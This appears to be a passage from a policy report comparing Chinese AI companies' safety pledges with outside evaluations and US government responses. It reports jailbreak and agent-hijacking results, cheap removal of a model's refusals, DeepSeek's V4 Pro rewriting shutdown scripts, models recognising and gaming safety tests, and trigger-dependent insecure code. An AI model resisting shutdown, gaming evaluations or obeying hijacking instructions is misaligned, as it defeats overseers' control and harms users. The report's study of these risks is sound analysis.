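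The numbers critics quote most come from the first evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. It covers 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, which uses hidden instructions to turn an AI agent against its user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

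CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so V3.1, released in August 2025, was no better on these tests. In July the Future of Life Institute had advised DeepSeek to "address extreme jailbreak vulnerability before next release", but DeepSeek evidently hadn't managed it. The 94% figure is credible because it agrees with Cisco's test and with DeepSeek's own results for R1 without its filter.

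The comparison with American models is more open to criticism. All four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest scores in the AI Safety Index. CAISI included no model from Meta or xAI, although Cisco had found Meta's Llama 3.1 nearly as easy to jailbreak as R1. The gap between 94% and 8% might therefore have been much smaller if CAISI had compared DeepSeek with Llama or Grok. Only one of the four, gpt-oss, has open weights, and the pooled figure doesn't show how it compared with the closed models.

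The presentation was also a problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. This matters to users who want accurate answers, but it has nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and combining propaganda with those risks makes it harder to see what DeepSeek is accused of.

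### CAISI on Moonshot and Z.ai

CAISI's next two evaluations added little about safety. CAISI reported capability scores and censorship for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI (2026) reported only capability and cost for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

The V4 Pro evaluation is still useful, because the danger of weak safeguards depends on how capable the model is. CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the odds of success depend only on the difference:

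p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested about two months. CAISI's estimate is better because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public.

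The gap matters most in hacking, where American and British testers broadly agree. America's CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Britain's AISI found it level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and with an older Claude model on longer ones. AISI estimated that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

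CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of these evaluations on safeguards, with mixed results. Testers sent the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 known hijacking attacks succeeded. Against an automated search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

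But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit step by step. Z.ai had apparently trained it to recognise malicious wording more than dangerous work. Refusing all such work would also hinder defenders, who write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored the answers for willingness and detail but not correctness, so its scores don't measure how much the answers would help someone.

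CAISI also ran the American and Chinese models differently. It reached the American models through their makers' services, with filters switched on for the safeguard tests. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filter, and warned that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results. The Chinese models' results, like DeepSeek's unfiltered scores for R1, therefore describe the downloaded models and not the companies' chatbots. CAISI called these results a lower bound because it used only prompts and left the models' trained refusals in place.

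In July 2026, the British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the testers took this to mean that it can attack small, poorly defended networks without help once it is inside. Real attacks would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately planted attack route.

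Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the evaluation shows what the models can do but does not compare how willing they are to do it. They published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before the planned deadline for releasing its weights. An outside test can evidently be done between launch and open release, though nothing suggests that Moonshot's decision depended on this one.

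### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models independently and is designed to show trends, whereas CAISI's tests measure models at a single point in time. The platform covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and includes American models such as GPT and Claude alongside Chinese ones. For each area, it combines a model's scores on capability and safety tests into a single risk index, which is higher for more capable models and lower for safer ones.

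Suppose, to simplify, that the index were a model's capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests it fails to resist. A model with a capability of 40 that resists half of them would score 20. A successor with a capability of 90 that resists 70% would score 27. Its risk would be about a third higher despite its better safeguards. An index of this kind can therefore get worse while a company is improving its safety training.

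In an early round of results, the highest index any model had reached rose over a year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas. The cyber offence indices of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose sharply at first, then fell.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that, in the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Misuse safeguards stop a model from helping criminals, while loss-of-control safety concerns the model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives users or resists being shut down. A company can train a model against misuse with a long list of bad requests, and both Chinese registration and foreign critics give it a reason to do so. They put much less pressure on companies to prevent loss of control.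 DeepSeek's V4 Pro fits this pattern, since Concordia AI later found its safety much improved overall but also caught it rewriting shutdown scripts.

On 12 August Concordia AI reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, between the two reports. New versions of a benchmark usually have harder or different tests, so some of the increase may come from the change of method. It is unlikely that all of it does, because CAISI and AISI, using other tests, also found that open-weight models had become much better at hacking by the summer of 2026.

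Concordia AI has worked with DeepSeek and Z.ai, two of the companies it measures. Its index shows rising risks, which a company would be unlikely to advertise, but foreign readers still have reason to want someone else to reproduce the results.

### Where the three agree and disagree

All three suggest that Chinese developers have been behind the best American ones on resistance to misuse. The Future of Life Institute has scored Z.ai above DeepSeek in every edition of its index that graded both, and CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak and hijack than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models it used for comparison. The index and the platform both show loss of control as the weak point. In the index, no company has scored above D+ in Existential Safety, and all three Chinese companies got an F in 2026.

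Outside grades and tests disagree about whether Chinese developers' safety is improving. All three Chinese companies' index scores fell between December 2025 and July 2026, while Concordia AI saw misuse safeguards improving over the same period. Z.ai's Risk Assessment grade went from D+ to F shortly before CAISI found its newest model unusually robust for an open-weight one. Disclosure probably explains the difference. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so reviewers had no company data with which to credit the model's greater resistance.

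They also differ on how far the problem is specific to Chinese companies. CAISI's figures show a wide gap between Chinese and American models because they compare DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic. The index also covers Meta, xAI and Mistral, and in it some Western companies do as badly as the Chinese ones or worse. The index gives the better answer to this question, because a claim about nationality needs more than two American companies.

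None of the three compares a company's conduct before and after it signed a pledge, so an improvement in GLM-5.2's refusals could come from the Seoul commitments, from customers' complaints or from better training methods. They also don't measure how much a model would help a real person do harm. That would take a controlled trial in which some volunteers attempt a dangerous task with the model and others without it. The institute found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship models it graded in 2026.

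Tests of behaviour are also becoming less reliable. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a research laboratory's finding that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario as probably fictional. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get a good score from CAISI or Concordia AI and still be dangerous in use.

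## How Western analysts and officials read the commitments

Grades and tests show how Chinese companies compare with Western ones, but they do not explain why the companies make safety commitments or whether those commitments should make foreigners trust them more. Some analysts think China is adopting international safety norms. Others point to promises that companies have not kept, or think Chinese companies care about safety only as far as their regulators require. American officials have mostly ignored the commitments and judged Chinese developers by their ties to the state.

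### Signs of convergence

Singer made the hopeful case in January 2025, a month after the industry pledge. The pledge shares so much language with the Seoul commitments that he thought Seoul had directly inspired it. He argued that China wrote its own version because it often prepares to join an international arrangement by first launching a domestic one in the Communist Party's vocabulary. In October 2023, for example, Beijing announced a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the British-led statement on AI risks.

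Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish safety frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but neither published a framework. The other 14 companies that had joined only the Chinese pledge did not sign.

The Chinese pledge differs most from the Seoul commitments on the most important point, red lines. Singer described these as the core of the Seoul commitments and noted that the Chinese pledge has a different focus. He suggested that Beijing wanted to be seen embracing AI, and that red lines might have looked like a return to its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid pandemic. That is plausible, but it means CAICT's drafters borrowed the parts that were easiest for companies to accept.

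Singer also argued that industry pledges in China tend to come before law. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the AIIA, led by CAICT officials, wrote recommendations and a self-discipline pledge, and Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to them. Those rules took effect in March 2022 and January 2023, roughly two to four years later. On the same schedule, a law based on the December 2024 pledge would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because recommendation feeds and fake videos can sway public opinion, which the government already wanted to control, and it has shown less urgency about bioweapons.

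Some specialists expect stricter rules. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum from July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China predicted more testing before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, thought any limits on foreign access to Chinese models might come from fear of leaking technology rather than concern about safety. If Beijing restricts open weights, its reasons will therefore matter, because a ban on exporting the best models without any tests for dangerous abilities would not be convergence on safety.

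*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a three-page memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. It collects statements by Chinese leaders and scholars. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. In January 2025, the week DeepSeek released R1, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum against "reckless competition among countries". In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent loss of control and to keep AI under human control.

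MIRI compiled these statements to show that China wants to coordinate with other countries. They are reasonable evidence of that, but much weaker evidence about Chinese companies, because none of them concerns a company's pledge. MIRI was also looking for encouraging statements, so the memo is not a balanced sample, and governments can easily make such statements without acting on them.

Xi's words count for more than most because Chinese officials and companies look to such speeches for guidance. Arcesati noted that this was his first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI, but she could not tell whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it.

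The study of CnAISDA by Singer and colleagues suggests that sincere and self-interested motives can combine. A small group of Chinese scientists began raising AI safety in the late 2010s, and attending international meetings such as the Bletchley summit gave their concern legitimacy at home. The researchers thought the experts behind CnAISDA appeared genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed it mainly to gain a part in global discussions. Something similar may be true of the companies, where safety staff could sincerely support a pledge that their managers signed for publicity.

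### Promises not kept

In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that China's policy put AI development and economic growth ahead of frontier safety.

The first claim still holds for the central promise, to publish a framework, since outsiders can find none from any of the three companies. But AI Frontiers also called compliance elsewhere "patchy", so breaking that promise does not show that the Chinese signatories were less sincere than the others that failed to publish.

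The second claim is more about the government than the companies. China is also not unusual in putting growth first. Singer and colleagues listed the Trump administration's emphasis on AI's opportunities over safety as one of the obstacles CnAISDA would face in working with the United States.

One reply to the sceptics is that Chinese safety institutions have become much stronger since 2025. Paul Triolo argues this in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations the Asia Society published after the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. He describes a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the technical tools for testing frontier models, while Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work on which risks to test for and how to govern them.

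Triolo also points out that there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to demand a company's model before release, or that its findings influence whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Better institutions can help a company keep its promises, but if the company breaks them, no independent evaluator has the power to stop a release.

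DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 is a better answer to the sceptics. Oddly, DeepSeek came closer than any other Chinese company to meeting the Seoul commitments, though it had never signed them. That is some evidence against judging a company's conduct by whether it signed.

### Safety as a duty to regulators

Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, reported, based on conversations at the conference, that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. They follow government rules, which they already find burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Chemical and biological weapons get comparatively little attention, and loss of control is largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

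The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Triolo notes that in China it has more often referred to public safety and social stability. A company that signs an *anquan* commitment may in good faith think first of network security and content filters. This would help explain why CAICT's example of a company setting red lines was Alibaba's list of rules on content, personal information and intellectual property.

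Graylin does not name the people he spoke to, and conference attendees are not a representative sample. But his account fits Concordia AI's finding that safety against loss of control had stagnated while safeguards against misuse improved.

Two later steps are harder to explain as compliance, because neither company was simply meeting an existing requirement. A month after the conference, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and there is no public sign that a regulator told it to. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess risks that Chinese registration does not test. Both companies may have been preparing for the stricter rules that Schaefer expects, so compliance could still be part of the explanation.

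Several of Graylin's contacts blamed the United States for thin testing at Chinese laboratories. They argued that chip export restrictions leave the laboratories less computing power for evaluations, which makes them more likely to cut corners. If Washington really cared about safety, they said, it would let China have more computing power.

The argument has some merit, because long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing time, and a laboratory short of chips has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one. But many of the missing steps are cheap. Cisco's jailbreak assessment of R1 cost less than $50. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises a report by two House committee chairmen, reports that it took an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and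 6%. Z.ai could have run the same worst-case test before publishing the weights, and writing a safety framework requires no chips. Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee care either, as xAI's failing grade in the AI Safety Index suggests. The people making the argument also want the controls lifted, and a company could use any extra chips to train stronger models instead of testing them.

Based on these conversations, Graylin expected Chinese officials to show little interest in proposals about loss of control, but more interest in joint work against criminals who use AI for hacking or weapons. Several people also told him, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work.

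### Zhipu on the Entity List

The American government has had one clear opportunity to take a Chinese company's safety commitment into account. On 16 January 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, almost eight months after Zhipu signed in Seoul. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export rules, and officials refuse one by default.

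The department gave its reason in one sentence in the Federal Register (2025), saying that the companies advance China's "military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It gave no evidence for this and mentioned neither the Seoul commitments nor the safety of Zhipu's models.

American officials may list a company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A company could test its public models carefully and still help the Chinese army, so Zhipu's listing is not evidence that it was careless. Its safety pledge also did not address the accusation behind the listing.

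Commitments between governments do sometimes affect the list. In the same rule, the department removed three Indian nuclear organisations, saying this would support energy cooperation that both countries' leaders had committed to. But a voluntary promise by one company is unlikely to get it removed, because the committee of government departments that runs the list adds companies by majority vote and removes them only unanimously.

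Taking part in international safety work did not protect Chinese institutions from US trade restrictions. AI Frontiers reports that in March 2025 the United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, to its Entity List, a month after CnAISDA launched. The listing does not forbid scientists to talk to each other, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage such exchanges.

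MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that Zhipu's listing would do similar damage. But the company continued to cooperate, at least on safety. It answered all three of the Future of Life Institute's later surveys and helped write the recommendations on open weights.

### The House chairmen's report

American politicians' complaints about Chinese AI have also mainly concerned the Chinese state. In April 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). The committee accused the company of sending American users' data to China and of training on data unlawfully obtained from American AI companies.

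In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assessed seven Chinese developers, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, and warned that wide adoption of their systems gives Beijing leverage even if nobody there acts on it (CNAS, 2026). If that is right, a developer's good intentions offer little protection, because the danger comes from dependence on its systems.

The chairmen of two House committees followed the same logic in a joint report published on 20 November 2026. Their press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes an investigation into where the models came from, how developers trained them and whether they copied American ones. None of the report's five findings, its groups of recommendations or its two public annexes is about safety commitments. One annex covers Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyberspace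 force, and the other covers state support for AI developers.

In the foreword, the chairmen introduce Zhipu as a company on the Entity List. They warn that its newest model can build complete hacking exploits on its own and that anyone can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Unlike the accusations about ties to the army, this warning concerns safety, and outside tests of GLM-5.3 support it. The passage leaves out Z.ai's two-week delay. That is understandable, because the delay did little to reduce the danger, but it means readers don't learn that Z.ai publicly acknowledged the model's hacking skill before publishing the weights.

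The chairmen also treat new licences as a warning sign. They point out, without naming the licences, that some large commercial users now have to negotiate separate agreements, and they see this as a step towards making customers depend on Chinese suppliers. GLM-5.3's review clause for very large companies is similar, and Z.ai presents it as a security measure. The clause could serve both purposes, so readers may see it as caution or as a trap, depending on their sympathies.

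Two of the chairmen's concerns are harder for Chinese developers to dismiss. One is actual misuse. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Critics had warned about this sort of harm, but one case does not show how often it happens or whether a model with stronger refusals would have stopped the attacker.

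The other concern is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports that the chairmen worried in April 2026 that models made this way might lack the safeguards of the American originals. That is plausible, because a developer can copy a model's skill at coding without copying its refusals. Developers could address this concern by publishing safety test results for the finished model, but they rarely do.

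The chairmen's deepest suspicion is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite researchers who found that some of the models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Open weights let outsiders download models and search them for such behaviour. The chairmen recommend testing Chinese models systematically, but also barring them from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions. That ban would depend on where a model came from, so a Chinese developer's care would not count in its favour.

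The South China Morning Post's *US draft bill targets Beijing's AI rise* describes a 2026 draft spending bill in Congress that would have the State Department compare American and Chinese approaches to AI safety. That comparison would be a natural place to weigh the commitments against what companies have done.

### How the Chinese side explains itself

The industry pledge's appeal to the global community's trust and the Seoul statement by Zhipu's chief executive were attempts to reassure. Both came before R1, so they were not replies to the later charge of recklessness.

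Official media have answered the critics more directly, but with a different argument. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack. It said that some American political elites had long viewed Chinese models with prejudice, and it quoted experts who said that openness and cooperation deal with AI risks better than blocking technology does.

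The article defends Chinese AI on the grounds that its openness makes it useful, not that its developers have promised to be careful. The episode doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was safe, because a model that will analyse an attack for a victim may also help an attacker plan one.

The people Graylin met in Shanghai were more concerned about US restrictions than about reputation. They most often asked that Washington take Chinese companies off its sanctions, export-control and risk lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own designations. Those Graylin met were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. A Chinese executive could therefore reasonably conclude that safety commitments have little influence in Washington.

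Washington may not be the main audience. In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, argued that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns, particularly in markets where adoption will affect global competition. She thought it was not yet clear whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought Beijing was addressing its July speeches and plans to developing countries, not American policymakers.

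It is unclear whether those countries want to hear about safety. Graylin reports that in more than 1,500 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. A Chinese developer would probably find it easier to win over a foreign ministry with cheap models and training than with a safety framework.

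### What critics and buyers did

American buyers seem to have paid the commitments little attention. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes a letter to the delivery company in which the committee chairmen acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and scope for customisation. The chairmen did not mention the developers' safety practices as a reason in that passage.

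The maker of Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on a model from Moonshot, which has signed neither the Chinese pledge nor the Seoul commitments. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families in more than trivial ways. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba signed the Chinese pledge, but Airbnb publicly defended itself on other grounds. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Airbnb said that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran the few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers. This keeps customers' data out of China but does not make the models harder to misuse.

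Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security and safety in pursuit of lower costs. That is too harsh, since the committees' investigators reviewed internal evaluation records as well as the companies' written answers, so at least some buyers were testing the models. A better explanation is that a buyer who can download and examine a model has less need for the developer's assurances. In Spence's terms, a signal is most valuable when the buyer cannot observe quality directly.

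Published tests have impressed critics more than pledges have. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark noted that Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 risk evaluations came close to American and British ones in the risks they covered and the methods they used. But in written answers to Congress that September, Clark still used DeepSeek's test results to argue for tighter chip controls.

There is no publicly known case of an American official easing a restriction, or a company buying a Chinese model, because of a safety commitment. The most detailed evidence has also come very late. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared six days after the House chairmen's report, and DeepSeek's risk policy followed a week later.
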